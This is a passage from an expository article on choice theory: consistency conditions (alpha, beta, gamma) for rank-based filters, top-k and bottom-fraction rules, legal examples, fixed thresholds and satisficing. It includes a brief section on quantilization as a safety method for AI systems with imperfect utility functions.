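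The fraction filter, by contrast, satisfies the weaker axiom but has no fixed capacity. It always permits the upper part of a single ranking, so every permitted option ranks above every forbidden one. But it permits two options from {x, y, z} and only one from {x, y}, which no filter with a fixed capacity would do. A filter can therefore satisfy the axiom while violating alpha, beta and gamma together.

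#### A proof for the top two

Keeping the top two meets both conditions. To prove the converse, say that a beats b if the filter permits a and forbids b in some menu. The weaker axiom ensures that no two options beat each other.

Three options cannot form a cycle either. When the menu contains only those three, the filter forbids exactly one, so both of the others beat it. In a cycle, each option would beat one of the others, but the forbidden option beats neither.

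Suppose there is a longer cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c, and so on back to a. From {a, b, c}, the filter cannot forbid a, because b would then beat a. It cannot forbid b, because c would then beat b. It must forbid c, so a beats c, and we can drop b from the cycle. Repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three, which we have ruled out.

Because there are no cycles, we can rank all the options strictly and completely, with each option above those it beats. In any menu, every permitted option ranks above every forbidden one. The filter permits two options whenever the menu has at least two, so it keeps the top two.

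#### Changing rankings and changing capacities

A school may deliberately use more than one ranking. Boston's school district aimed to give neighbourhood children priority for half of each school's seats. Doğan and colleagues study rules that go through the seats in a fixed order and give each one to the remaining applicant who ranks highest for that seat. These rules fill the available seats and satisfy alpha, but they violate the weaker axiom unless a single ranking could have produced their choices. For example, a rule with two seats chooses the two extremes if the second seat reverses the first seat's ranking.

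The number of seats may also vary. If the weaker axiom is applied separately for each number, a manufacturer could rank suppliers by price when it keeps one and by emissions when it keeps two. Doğan and colleagues show that a single ranking explains all the choices exactly when the filter is capacity-filling and the axiom also holds between menus with different numbers of seats.

*Choice and Market Design* (2021) gives the same filters another interpretation. An agent that keeps the top k options behaves as if it compared sets of at most k options and chose the best set, provided its preferences over sets are "responsive". This roughly means that replacing a member of a set with a higher-ranked option improves the set.

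### Choosing within the top k(S)

The fraction filter and the two fixed-number rules each permit the top k(S) options of a ranking, where k(S) may depend on the menu S. For a menu of n options, k(S) is n − ⌊qn⌋ under the fraction filter, the larger of 1 and n − k if the rule excludes the lowest k, and the smaller of n and k if it keeps the top k. Order-k rationality, the theory of Barberà and colleagues, requires only that an agent choose one of these options. The agent may choose among them in any way, such as by maximising a second objective or picking at random. An observer who sees the agent choose x from S therefore learns only that at least n − k(S) options in S rank below x, and a record of choices fits the theory exactly when one ranking meets all these requirements. Barberà and colleagues give an efficient test that builds such a ranking from the bottom up. It starts with the options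 the agent never chose, then repeatedly adds any option that has at least n − k(S) already placed options below it in every menu S from which the agent chose it. The record fits if every option is eventually placed. For example, no ranking fits an agent who is required to avoid the bottom half but chooses x over y, y over z and z over x.

### Measuring the fraction by probability

A rule can measure a fraction by probability instead of by counting options. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one such proposal, quantilization, by its researcher Jessica Taylor. The method is for AI systems whose utility function may omit something that people care about. Given a base probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one, the system sorts the actions by expected utility and draws one at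 random from, say, the top tenth of the distribution. The random draw is essential, because a maximiser limited to the top tenth would still take the highest-ranked action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the key bound, which is that drawing from the top tenth makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of drawing from the base distribution.

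Weighting by probability solves the problem of duplicates. Suppose r, x, y and z have a probability of 1/4 each, and the system draws from the top half, which is r and x. If we split r or z into three variants that share its probability, r and x still make up the top half. A filter that counts options would instead forbid x if we split r, and permit y if we split z. Splitting an option doesn't change how much probability lies above any other option, so the weighted rule meets both requirements adapted earlier from independence of clones.

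This works only if the variants share the original option's probability. If the base distribution instead gives every entry the same probability, splitting z into three gives its variants half the total probability, and y moves into the top half.

The cut-off still depends on the menu if some actions are unavailable and we rescale the probabilities of the others to add up to 1. When only x, y and z are available, each has a probability of 1/3. The top half then contains all of x's 1/3 and 1/6 from y, so drawing from it selects x with probability 2/3 and y with probability 1/3. The table gives these probabilities for all four menus from the earlier example.

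| Menu | r | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| x, y, z | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| r, y, z | 2/3 | – | 1/3 | 0 |
| r, x, y, z | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

If an action counts as permitted when its probability is above zero, the permitted sets are the same as under the ban on the bottom half, so alpha, beta and gamma all fail again.

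## Which rank-based filters pass the tests

In the table below, "holds" means the filter satisfies the condition for every ranking and menu, and "fails" means the filter violates it for some rankings and menus.

| Filter | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | holds | holds | holds |
| Permit only the best | holds | holds | holds |
| Permit options within a fixed limit, or everything if none is within it | holds | holds | holds |
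| Exclude the worst | fails | holds | holds |
| Exclude the lowest k | fails | holds | holds |
| Veto the worst of several joint favourites | fails | holds | holds |
| Permit only the second best | fails | holds | fails |
| Maximal filter | holds | fails, except with tiers | holds |
| Rejection filter | fails | fails, except with tiers | holds |
| Exclude options that a mixture dominates | holds | fails | fails |
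| Keep the top k, for k ≥ 2 | holds | fails | fails |
| Fill k ≥ 2 places in turn, each from its own ranking | holds | fails | fails |
| Permit the best and the worst | holds | fails | fails |
| Permit the best on each of two rankings | holds | fails | fails |
| Exclude the bottom fraction | fails | fails | fails |

The mixture rule fails beta because it permits both x and r when they are the only options, but forbids only x of the two once s is added. The seat-by-seat school rules fill places in turn, a procedure that *Sequential choice functions and stability problems* (2024) also studies. If every place uses the same ranking, this procedure is equivalent to keeping the top k, so it also fails beta and gamma.

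The ban on the worst has the same three entries if the ranking has ties and the rule excludes only a unique worst option. This version is the mirror image of Baigent and Gaertner's rule. An option that is uniquely last in a menu is also uniquely last in any smaller menu of two or more that contains it, so adding options to a menu of two or more never makes a permitted option forbidden.

Permitting only the second best fails gamma because an option can be second to a on one menu and second to b on another, but third when a and b are both available. Beta-plus, the stronger condition, does imply gamma, as Brandt and Dong note. Suppose a filter satisfies beta-plus and permits x in both S and T. It must permit some option in S ∪ T. If that option is in S, beta-plus requires the filter to permit in S ∪ T everything it permits in S, including x. The same argument works if the option is in T.

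Only three filters in the table satisfy all the conditions: permitting everything, which ignores the ranking; permitting only the best, which ignores the second objective; and a fixed limit, which depends on how an option ranks against the others only when every option exceeds the limit. A more sophisticated rank-based rule can't do much better.

### What alpha does to a ban on the worst

Suppose the ranking is strict and complete, and a filter forbids the worst option of every menu of two or more. If the filter also satisfies alpha, it permits only the best option of every menu.

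To prove this, suppose the filter permits x in a menu T, and let y be any other option in T. By alpha, the filter permits x in {x, y}. It forbids the worse option of that pair, so x ≻ y. This holds for every such y, so x is the best option in T. The filter has to permit something from T, so it permits only the best option.

The last step uses the assumption that F(T) is never empty. Without it, the proof shows only that the filter permits nothing except the best option. For example, a manufacturer might buy only from the cleanest bidder, and only if that bidder emits at most 4 tonnes. This policy satisfies alpha and always rules out the dirtiest of several bidders, but it permits no bidder when they all emit more than 4 tonnes.

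The proof requires only that the filter forbid the worse option in pairs. It holds whatever the filter does with the worst option of a longer menu, and even if the filter also uses prices, dates or the number of bidders. A manufacturer that never buys from the dirtier of two bidders can therefore satisfy alpha only by always buying from the cleanest bidder, whatever the price.

A ban on the worst option was appealing because it leaves most of the menu to the second objective. Requiring alpha removes that advantage entirely, because the constraint then becomes ordinary maximisation of the ranking.

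### Filters that look only at position

Whether a position-only filter permits an option depends only on the option's rank in the menu and the menu's size. Under a strict ranking, the filter is a list of permitted ranks for each menu size, such as first out of two and the first two out of three. Keeping the top k and excluding the worst, the lowest k or a bottom fraction are all position-only. A fixed limit of 4 tonnes isn't, because it permits the dirtier of two bidders in some pairs but not in others.

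A position-only filter that satisfies alpha and beta must permit every option, only the best option of every menu, or only the worst option of every menu. Which of these it does depends on its rule for pairs.

The filter must permit at least one option from a pair, so there are three possible rules for pairs.

- If it permits only the better option, the previous proof applies, and it permits only the best option of every menu.
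- If it permits only the worse option, the same proof with the ranking reversed shows that it permits only the worst option of every menu.
- If it permits both, take any menu S and any option x that the filter permits there. Let y be another option in S. The filter permits both x and y in {x, y}, so by beta it permits both or neither in S. It permits x, so it permits y. Since y could be any other option, the filter permits everything in S.

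All the cases use the assumption that the filter always permits at least one option. This assumption rules out a fourth rule for pairs, under which the filter permits neither option, and in the last case it guarantees that the option x exists.

#### Replacing beta with gamma

Alpha and gamma leave the same three filters. The arguments for the cases where the filter permits only one option from each pair used alpha but not beta, so they still hold. Now suppose the filter permits both options in every pair. Let x be any option in a menu S of two or more options. S is the union of the pairs that consist of x and one other member of S. The filter permits x in each of those pairs, so by repeated use of gamma it permits x in S. The filter therefore permits every option in S.

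This argument doesn't need an option x that the filter already permits in S, so it uses the non-emptiness assumption only for pairs. Brandt and Harrenstein state alpha and gamma as a single condition, which they credit to Thomas Schwartz. Under this condition, if an option belongs to two menus, the filter permits it in their union exactly when it permits it in both. Splitting S into pairs then gives Sen's formula.

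For filters in general, alpha and gamma are weaker than alpha and beta, as the traveller's choices showed. Vázquez Corte cites a result from Hervé Moulin's 1985 work that alpha and beta together are equivalent to alpha, gamma and a condition on pairs: if the filter permits x from {x, y} and y from {y, z}, it permits x from {x, z}. The traveller's near-ties violate the condition on pairs. A position-only filter can't, because it applies one rule to every pair, and all three possible rules satisfy the condition.

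#### All the filters on three options

With only three possible options, every position-only filter is easy to check. There are three rules for pairs and seven non-empty sets of places in a menu of three, which makes 21 filters.

Nine of the filters satisfy alpha. A filter that permits both options in every pair satisfies it whichever of the seven possible sets it permits from three options, while each of the other two rules for pairs allows only one set. Fifteen satisfy beta, which restricts only the filters that permit both options in every pair and requires them to permit all three options. Nine satisfy gamma. Only three satisfy both alpha and beta, and the same three are the only ones to satisfy both alpha and gamma.

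#### A law with the same structure

In *The Leveling Axiom*, Sandroni and Katz (2023) study agents who maximise a second objective within the limits of the law. Their leveling axiom says that if a constraint permits both options in each of the three pairs from {x, y, z}, it must also permit all three when they are offered together. They show that beta and gamma each imply the axiom, using the arguments above for menus of three. They too note that the argument from beta needs at least one option to be permissible.

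They argue that the law of negligence violates the axiom. A factory owner can shut the factory, run a cleaner process that costs slightly more, or run the current process, whose pollution is low enough to be lawful. They say the owner may choose either option when only two of these are available. When all three are available, running the current process would be negligent, because a cleaner technology exists at a similar cost. If the owner cannot shut the factory, perhaps because a parent company has ordered production, they treat the failure to switch to the cleaner process as an omission, which is lawful.

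A rule that ranks the options by cleanliness and keeps the top two gives these same permissions. Because the law permits both options in every pair, beta and gamma would each require it to permit all three when all three are available. Someone who agrees with Sandroni and Katz about the pairs and about negligence has to give up both conditions.

### Counting the options above and below

Knowing an option's place and the size of the menu is the same as knowing how many options rank above it and how many rank below. The pair (m, j) stands for an option with m above and j below, on a menu of m + j + 1 options. The option is the best on its menu when m = 0 and the worst when j = 0. We can describe a position-only filter by the set of pairs (m, j) it permits.

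| Filter | Permitted pairs (m, j) | A lowering that makes the option forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | all | none |
| Permit only the best | m = 0 | none |
| Keep the top k | m < k | none |
| Permit the best and the worst | m = 0 or j = 0 | none |
| Exclude the lowest k | m = 0 or j ≥ k | (1, k) to (1, k − 1) |
| Exclude the bottom half | m ≤ j | (1, 1) to (1, 0) |
| Permit only the second best | m = 1, or m = j = 0 | (1, 1) to (0, 1) |

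Alpha holds exactly when lowering either number in a permitted pair always gives another permitted pair.

Removing options from a menu can lower the number of options above or below x, but can't raise either number. So if the set of permitted pairs is closed under lowering, x stays permissible in every smaller menu that contains it, as alpha requires. Conversely, suppose alpha holds and the filter permits (m, j). Take a menu where x has m options above it and j below. We can reach any pair with lower numbers by deleting options above or below x, and alpha requires the filter to permit x in each resulting menu. This proof doesn't assume that the filter always permits something.

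The last column of the table shows that the failing filters differ in which removal makes them fail. Excluding the lowest k or the bottom half fails when a lower-ranked option is removed, while permitting only the second best fails when the best option is removed.

Sandroni and Katz give a legal example of a rule that permits only the best and worst options, ranked here by lives saved. A rescuer could save two people by taking a third party's medicine. They argue that the rescuer may save both people or neither, but may not take the medicine and save only one, because infringing property rights is lawful only if it does as much good as possible. If only two of the three outcomes are available, they consider either one lawful. Any outcome permitted from the full menu is therefore also permitted from the pairs that contain it, so the rule satisfies alpha.

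#### Rules that keep the top of the menu

The filters in Barberà and colleagues' framework keep the top k(S) options of a menu S. If k(S) depends only on the size of the menu, alpha holds exactly when, once menus are large enough for the filter to forbid something, adding options never raises the number permitted.

To see why, suppose the filter keeps the top k options from a menu of n. If k is less than n, we can delete an option ranked below the kth without changing the kth option's rank, so alpha requires the filter to keep at least k options from a menu of n − 1. If the filter keeps all n options, alpha requires it to keep all n − 1 from the smaller menu. Conversely, if the filter meets both requirements at every menu size, deleting one option never makes a permitted option forbidden. We can reach any smaller menu by deleting options one at a time, so the filter satisfies alpha.

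A manufacturer could therefore accept every bidder on lists of up to five, the cleanest five on lists of six to 19, and the cleanest three on lists of 20 or more. A ban on the bottom tenth fails because it keeps nine bidders out of ten but ten out of eleven.

#### The cost of forbidding the worst even once

If a position-only filter satisfies alpha and forbids the worst option of a menu of k + 1 options, it permits at most the top k options from any menu, however long. This is because forbidding that option rules out the pair (k, 0), and alpha then rules out every pair with k or more options above, since lowering its numbers would lead to (k, 0). For example, a filter that forbids the worst of ten bidders can permit at most nine bidders out of 1,000. The same reasoning applies to a ban that starts only at some minimum menu size.

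Among position-only filters that satisfy alpha and forbid the worst of k + 1 options, the most permissive one keeps the top k. This extends the earlier result about the ban on the worst. If a filter forbids the worse option of a pair, k is 1, so it can permit only the best.

#### The best or the worst is always permissible

If menus can be of any size, a position-only filter that satisfies alpha must either always permit a menu's best option or always permit its worst.

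Suppose it did neither. Then it would forbid the best option in some menu of p options and the worst in some menu of q options. Because it forbids the worst of q, it permits only options in the top q − 1 places of any menu. By the same argument with the ranking reversed, forbidding the best of p means it permits only options in the bottom p − 1 places. These two groups don't overlap in a menu of p + q − 2 or more options, so the filter would permit nothing there, which contradicts the assumption that it always permits something.

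The limit on menu size can be small. Suppose a shopper accepts an item when at most one available item is more expensive and at most one is cheaper. The shopper then accepts only the middle item from three and either item from two. These choices satisfy alpha. But with four items, nothing is acceptable, because every item has at least two others that are more expensive or at least two that are cheaper. If four items can ever be on sale together, a position-only rule that avoids both extremes in menus of three and always accepts something has to violate alpha.

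Filters that are not position-only cannot be described as simply, but Brandt and Dong mention a general counterpart for cases where the possible options are countable. A filter satisfies alpha exactly when it picks each menu's unbeaten options under a relation that may vary between menus but keeps every strict preference when options are added. The condition for gamma was instead that strict preferences persist when options are removed.

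### When the final choice is consistent

*On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models* (2024) treats a model of two-step choice as the collection of filters it allows. The second step is the same in every such model, since picking a single option from whatever remains requires a strict ordering. A natural question is therefore which filters give consistent final choices for every second objective.

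The filters that pass are those that satisfy both alpha and beta. With such a filter, final choices satisfy alpha whatever strict second objective the agent has. If a filter fails either condition, some strict second objective makes the final choices fail alpha.

The first half already followed from the fact that such a filter maximises a single ordering, but there is also a direct proof. Suppose the agent takes x from a menu T but y from a subset S that still contains x. By alpha, the filter permits x as well as y in S, so y must be better on the second objective. By beta, the filter also permits y in T, so the agent would not have taken x there.

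Suppose the filter fails alpha, so that it permits x in T but forbids x in a smaller menu S that also contains x. If the second objective ranks x first, the agent takes x from T but not from S.

Finally, suppose the filter fails beta. It permits x and y in S, but in a larger menu T it permits x and forbids y. If the second objective ranks y first and x second, the agent takes y from S and x from T. The final choices then fail alpha, because x was available in S but the agent didn't choose it there.

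The non-emptiness assumption only guarantees a final choice from every menu. Both directions would still hold without it if we let the agent choose nothing whenever the filter permits nothing.

#### Two rules about killing

*The (Non) Economic Properties of the Law* (2021) contains a legal example of each kind of failure. In the first, a robber demands a wallet. If the victim can only hand it over or kill the robber, the law forbids killing. If the victim can also keep the wallet by enduring a severe beating, the law often permits all three options, according to the paper, since nobody should have to give up property under threat of a beating. Killing is then lawful when all three options are available but not when the beating is removed, so alpha fails, although beta and gamma hold. A law-abiding victim who most wants to kill the robber does so when enduring the beating is an option and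 hands over the wallet when it isn't.

The other example concerns self-defence against a deadly attack. If someone can only kill the attacker or stand their ground at serious risk of death, they may do either. If they can also escape, the paper's version of the law forbids killing but still permits standing their ground. If they can only kill or escape, they must escape. This law satisfies alpha and gamma but fails beta. If a law-abiding person prefers killing to standing their ground, and standing their ground to escaping, their choices between pairs of options form a cycle, because the law makes them choose escape over killing. According to the paper, some American states with "stand your ground" laws permit killing even when escape is possible.

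#### How many second objectives cause trouble

A filter that fails a test may still give consistent choices for a particular second objective. When b's price rose to 120, for example, the manufacturer's purchases followed a single ordering. A second objective can rank three options in six orders, and the filters differ in how many of these make the final choices fail alpha. With a ban on the worst and a ≻ b ≻ c, the choices fail for the three orders that place b above a. With a rule that keeps the top two under the same ranking, they fail for the two orders that place c first. With the maximal filter and the three suppliers where a dominates c, they fail only for the order c, b, a.

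As the number of options grows, a ban on the worst gives consistent choices for a much smaller share of the second objective's possible orders. The choices are consistent only if the second objective ranks all the options except the overall worst exactly as the constraint does. The worst can go anywhere in the second objective's order, so with ten options, 10 of the 3,628,800 possible orders give consistent choices. In all ten cases, the agent always takes the available option that the constraint ranks highest.

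This result and the one about positions together imply that only three position-only filters give consistent final choices for every second objective. The agent maximises the second objective without constraint under one of them, and the second objective has no effect under the other two.

#### What an observer can detect

An observer who knows the filter and sees the agent's final choices may want to know whether any second objective explains them. The obvious test is to look for a direct contradiction, where the agent chooses x from one menu and y from another even though the filter permitted both options in both menus. Sandroni and Katz show that, for three options, this test is sufficient if and only if the filter satisfies the leveling axiom.

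Suppose the factory owner's choices from pairs form a cycle. No second objective could explain them, because the negligence law permits both options in every pair. But if the law permits only shutting down and the cleaner process from the full menu, the owner can choose whichever of the two they chose when only those two were available. No two choices then contradict each other, so the observer has to look for the cycle instead of comparing choices two at a time. If the law permitted all three options from the full menu, any choice from it would contradict one of the choices from pairs.

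The leveling axiom is not enough when there are more than three options. Sandroni and Katz show this with the filters from the rational shortlist method, which satisfy the axiom but can hide a cycle of four options.

### Ties, dominance and empty menus

The result about final choices involves no ranking, so it applies to any filter. The other results assume a strict and complete ranking, and they change if the ranking has ties or gaps.

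When the ranking has ties, a filter can permit all the options in the top tier of the menu, and only those. For example, if officials give each supplier a grade of A, B or C, the manufacturer can buy from the cheapest supplier with the highest grade on offer. This filter satisfies alpha and beta, and the second objective still affects the choice whenever several suppliers share the top grade. *The (Non) Economic Properties of the Law* calls a legal system of this form "ordered". The result about positions doesn't rule out this filter, because it can treat a tied pair differently from an untied one. If the ranking is strict, every tier has one member, so the filter permits only the best option.

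The proof about the worst option still restricts filters based on rankings with ties. Suppose a filter satisfies alpha and forbids the lower-ranked option in every pair that doesn't tie. If it permitted an option below the top tier, alpha would require it to permit that option in a pair with a top-tier option, but the filter forbids the lower-ranked option in that pair. So it can permit only top-tier options, and a ban on the bottom grade that leaves both A and B available fails alpha.

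Dominance is not position-only. Among the three suppliers with different emissions and accident records, a dominates c, while b and c are incomparable. The maximal filter therefore permits only a when the menu is a and c, but permits both suppliers when the menu is b and c. The earlier proof starts from a single rule for all pairs, and here there is none. When some options are incomparable, the number of options above and below a given option also no longer determines the size of the menu.

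Part of the counting method still works. Removing other options can't raise m, the number of options that dominate x, or j, the number that x dominates. So a filter satisfies alpha if lowering either number never makes a permitted option forbidden. The maximal filter, which permits x when m = 0, meets this condition. The rejection filter, which permits x when m = 0 or j ≥ 1, doesn't, because removing an option can change (m, j) from (1, 1), which is permitted, to (1, 0), which is forbidden.

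Schenone separates two requirements that together are equivalent to the weak axiom, and so to alpha and beta. The first is that choices from pairs form a complete and transitive preference, and the second is that choices from larger menus agree with those from pairs. This separation helps to explain why the maximal filter and position-only filters fail differently. The maximal filter, which bans dominated options, always meets the second requirement, so checking the pairs is enough to find any failure. A position-only filter always meets the first, so its failures appear only in larger menus and checking the pairs would miss them.

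The results also change for rules that may permit nothing, such as those van Hees and colleagues study. Consider a rule that permits everything on menus of up to three options and nothing on longer ones. It satisfies alpha, because a permitted option stays permitted when the menu shrinks. It satisfies beta, because the rule permits either everything or nothing on any larger menu. It is position-only but not one of the three filters that passed. It fails gamma, because an option permitted on two menus of three is forbidden on their union if the union has four or more options. So alpha and beta no longer guarantee gamma when a rule may permit nothing.

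*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* uses a version of the weak axiom that forbids only direct reversals between two options. If a rule permits x from a large menu and nothing from a smaller one that contains x, alpha fails but this version still holds, because no direct reversal occurs.

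## Changing the rule so that it passes

A rank-based constraint that fails the consistency conditions can be repaired in three ways. The first is to tighten the rule until it satisfies alpha. The second is to compare each option with a fixed population instead of with the rest of the menu, with a fallback for menus where no option is good enough. The third is to keep the rule and set the menu in advance. An example with five new suppliers shows the drawbacks of each repair.

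| Supplier | Audit score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| a | 90 | 120 |
| b | 75 | 110 |
| c | 60 | 100 |
| d | 45 | 90 |
| e | 30 | 80 |

Cleaner suppliers have higher scores. The original rule forbids the lowest-scoring bidder whenever at least three suppliers bid, and the manufacturer buys from the cheapest permitted supplier. The next table lists the suppliers that each version of the rule permits, with the cheapest last in each cell.

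| Bidders | Original rule | Tightened rule | Cut-off of 55 | Cut-off with fallback | List fixed at five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c, d | a, b | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c, d |
| a, b, c, d | a, b, c | a, b | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c, d |
| c, d, e | c, d | c, d | c | c | c, d |
| d, e | d, e | d, e | none | d | d |

The original rule fails alpha because it permits d when all five bid but forbids d if e withdraws.

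### Tightening the rule

The tightened version of a filter F permits an option only if F permits it in the menu itself and in every smaller menu that contains it:

F*(S) = {x ∈ S : x ∈ F(R) for every menu R ⊆ S that contains x}.

Alpha now holds by construction. If F* permits x in T, then F permits x in every menu inside T that contains x. When S is a smaller menu inside T that also contains x, every menu inside S is also inside T, so F* permits x in S.

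F* is the most permissive filter that satisfies alpha and forbids everything F forbids. If any such filter permits x in S, then by alpha it also permits x in every subset of S that contains x. F must permit x in those subsets too, so F* permits x in S.

Tightening a rule can make it forbid every option. If F permits only the second best, its tightened version permits nothing from a menu of three, because the middle option is the better one when paired with the worst, so F forbids it there. This can't happen if F always permits the top-ranked option, since that option is also top in every smaller menu that contains it. The rejection filter, which forbids dominated options that dominate nothing, avoids the problem for a similar reason. Its tightened version is the maximal filter, because any dominated option is rejected when paired with one that dominates it.

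When tightened, an ordinary ban on the worst permits only the best, as the earlier result about alpha requires. A ban that applies only to menus of at least m options becomes "keep the top m − 1". To prove this, suppose first that at least m − 1 options in S rank above x. Then x and m − 1 of them form a menu of m in which x is the worst, so the original rule forbids x there and the tightened rule forbids x in S. Now suppose fewer than m − 1 options rank above x. Any menu inside S in which x is the worst has fewer than m options, so the ban never applies to x and the tightened rule permits it.

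For the five suppliers, m is 3, so the tightened rule keeps the top two. When all five bid, the manufacturer pays 110 instead of 90.

#### What happens to a bottom fraction

Tightening the rule removes many more options when the menu is long. A ban on the bottom 10%, rounded down, forbids nothing until the menu has ten options, when it forbids one. Any option with at least nine others ranked above it is therefore forbidden in a menu made up of it and nine of those others. The ban never forbids any of the top nine, because it leaves at least nine options in every menu of ten or more. The tightened rule therefore permits only the top nine, so in a menu of 1,000 the number of permitted options falls from 900 to 9.

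For any other fraction q, the ban first has an effect when the menu has 1/q options, rounded up if necessary. The tightened rule keeps one fewer option than that.

| Bottom fraction excluded, rounded down | Permitted from 1,000 | Permitted after tightening |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 500 | 1 |
| One third | 667 | 2 |
| 10% | 900 | 9 |
| 1% | 990 | 99 |

Rounding up instead makes the result even stricter. Ten per cent of two options is 0.2, which rounds up to one, so the rule forbids the worse option of every pair. The tightened rule therefore permits only the best option, whereas the original rule permits 900 out of 1,000.

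Starting the ban at a larger menu size lets the tightened rule permit more options. If the ban on the bottom 10% applies only to menus of 100 or more, the tightened rule permits the top 90 options on those menus, however long they are. The drawback is that it forbids nothing on smaller menus, even one with 99 options.

#### Why the final choice can still reverse

Keeping more than one option satisfies alpha but fails beta. The manufacturer therefore buys from e when only d and e bid, but switches to d when c also bids.

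One might try to repair this too, by adding options to the permitted sets. Brandt and Dong show that there is a unique smallest way to do this for gamma, which they call the gamma-hull. It is unique because if several filters satisfy gamma, so does the rule that permits only the options they all permit, provided that rule always permits something. The gamma-hull of a filter permits the options that are permitted by every more permissive filter satisfying gamma.

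If a rule keeps the top two options, or any larger number, its gamma-hull permits everything, because a filter that permits both options in every pair must permit everything to satisfy gamma. Tightening such a rule for alpha and then loosening it for gamma therefore removes the constraint.

Loosening the rule can also repair alpha directly, by permitting an option if the original rule permits it in some larger menu. If a to e are the only possible suppliers, the loosened rule would permit a, b, c and d in every menu, because each ranks above e. It would forbid e only when at least three suppliers bid.

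### Ranking against a fixed population

The place of an option in its menu changes when other options come and go, but its place in a fixed population does not. Suppose auditors scored 200 suppliers last year and 80 of them scored below 55. The manufacturer could forbid any bidder whose score would fall in the bottom 40% of that population. This gives an absolute threshold:

F(S) = {x ∈ S : the score of x is at least 55}.

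Whether a supplier passes now depends only on its own score, so a supplier that passes in one menu passes in every menu that contains it. Alpha holds because the supplier still passes when the menu shrinks, and beta and gamma hold because it still passes when the menu grows.

The manufacturer can apply the threshold without knowing who else will bid. It doesn't need exact scores either, because it can compare each bidder with one supplier at the cut-off. Listing a bidder several times doesn't affect the others, though listing suppliers several times in the reference population could move the cut-off. The population also has to stay fixed, because if the auditors added each new bidder to it, enough low-scoring bids would lower the cut-off and let d pass.

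The threshold no longer serves the original rule's purpose, which was to rule out the dirtiest supplier on offer. If a, b and c are the only bidders, all three pass, including the dirtiest. If d and e are the only bidders, neither passes, so the rule is no longer a filter in the sense used here.

The threshold permits nothing from a menu exactly when every option on it is below the cut-off. Wilson (2020) proves a similar result in *Combining Two Choice Functions and Enforcing Natural Properties*. If any rule that satisfies alpha permits nothing from either of two menus, it permits nothing from their union.

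If the manufacturer can do without the order, buying from nobody may be the right response to d and e. If it must buy, it needs another rule.

### Falling back on the best available option

The simplest addition is to permit the best available option when nothing passes. The manufacturer would then buy from d when only d and e are available. With this fallback, alpha and beta hold in every menu, and the rule always permits something.

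To prove this, let f(x) be the score of x, let t be the threshold, and let the capped score g(x) be the lower of f(x) and t. With a threshold of 55, suppliers a, b and c all have a capped score of 55, while d keeps its 45 and e its 30.

The rule permits exactly the options with the highest score after scores are capped at t. If any option passes, the highest capped score is t, and every passing option has that score. If none passes, the cap changes no scores, so the rule permits the best option, or every option tied for best.

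The rule satisfies alpha because an option with the highest capped score in a menu also has the highest in any subset of that menu that contains it. It also satisfies beta. If the rule permits both x and y in a menu, their capped scores are equal, so in any larger menu that includes all the same options, either both have the highest capped score or neither does.

Together with the earlier result about filters that satisfy alpha and beta, this means that the manufacturer's purchases can't reverse, whatever the prices. The drawback is that the second objective has no influence when every option falls short, unless several tie for best. If d scored 54 and charged 1,000, and e scored 53 and charged 80, the manufacturer would still have to buy from d. Permitting everything when nothing passes would let it buy from e and would also satisfy alpha and beta. Falling back on the original ban would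 not satisfy both, because if four or more suppliers bid and all fell below the cut-off, it would again permit the second worst until the worst withdrew.

A fallback can have more than two stages. In an example of Wilson's, one colleague will eat at any canteen except Brookfield, and another wants one that is close. A helper could suggest the canteens that both accept or, if there are none, those that at least one accepts. If neither colleague accepts any, the helper could suggest every canteen. With this third stage, the rule always picks the canteens that the most people accept. The number of people who accept a canteen is again a single score, so alpha and beta hold.

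### Satisficing

A threshold can also replace maximisation, as Herbert Simon proposed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). People often lack the information or computing power to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough, which is now called satisficing. In Simon's example, someone selling a house considers any price of at least $15,000 acceptable. When offers arrive one at a time, the seller can take the first that meets this threshold, even though a later one might have been higher.

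The manufacturer's rule differs from Simon's procedure because it compares all the suppliers that pass and takes the cheapest. In Simon's procedure, the order of search, rather than a second objective, determines which of the passing options is chosen. If that order never changes, the choices fit a single ranking in which the options that pass come first, in order of search, and the others follow, ranked by the fallback. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) notes that satisficing is for this reason indistinguishable from maximising a preference if an observer sees only the sets of options. If the order varies, the seller can choose different options from the same set on different days.

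Models of satisficing also need a fallback for when no option is good enough. *Decisions over Sequences* describes Ariel Rubinstein's version, in which the agent then takes the last option on the list. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) describes a 2012 model by Papi in which the agent takes the best of the unsatisfactory options it has observed.

Simon suggested that the threshold, or "aspiration level", falls when good options are hard to find and rises when they are easy. A falling threshold need not cause inconsistency. If a buyer always starts at 55 and lowers the threshold in steps of 10 until something passes, the buyer is in effect sorting suppliers into tiers and accepting the highest tier available. But if the starting point depends on how earlier searches went, the buyer may accept d from a menu one day and reject it from the same menu the next. No filter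 can describe this behaviour, because a filter gives one permitted set for each menu.

#### Setting the threshold

Simon also worked out how a seller with enough information should set an acceptance price. Each day's price should equal the amount the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose the house must sell within three days, and each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day the seller accepts any offer and gets $15,000 on average, so the acceptance price on the second day is $15,000. With that price, the seller can expect $16,000 at the start of the second day, so the acceptance price on the first day is $16,000.

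The seller rejects $15,000 on the first day but accepts it on the second, because waiting is worth less by then. Simon observes that this calculation needs far more information than applying a threshold, since the seller must know the probabilities of all later offers. He expected real sellers to start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in.

A sample can also set the threshold. Barberà and colleagues describe an agent who looks at a certain number of options, then takes the first later one that is better than all of them, or the best of the sample if no later one is. With a sample of one and at least two options on the menu, the agent never takes the worst, because the chosen option is either better than the first one seen or is the first one seen and the best on the menu. The agent can obey a ban on the worst without ranking the whole menu.

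#### Thresholds that vary with the menu

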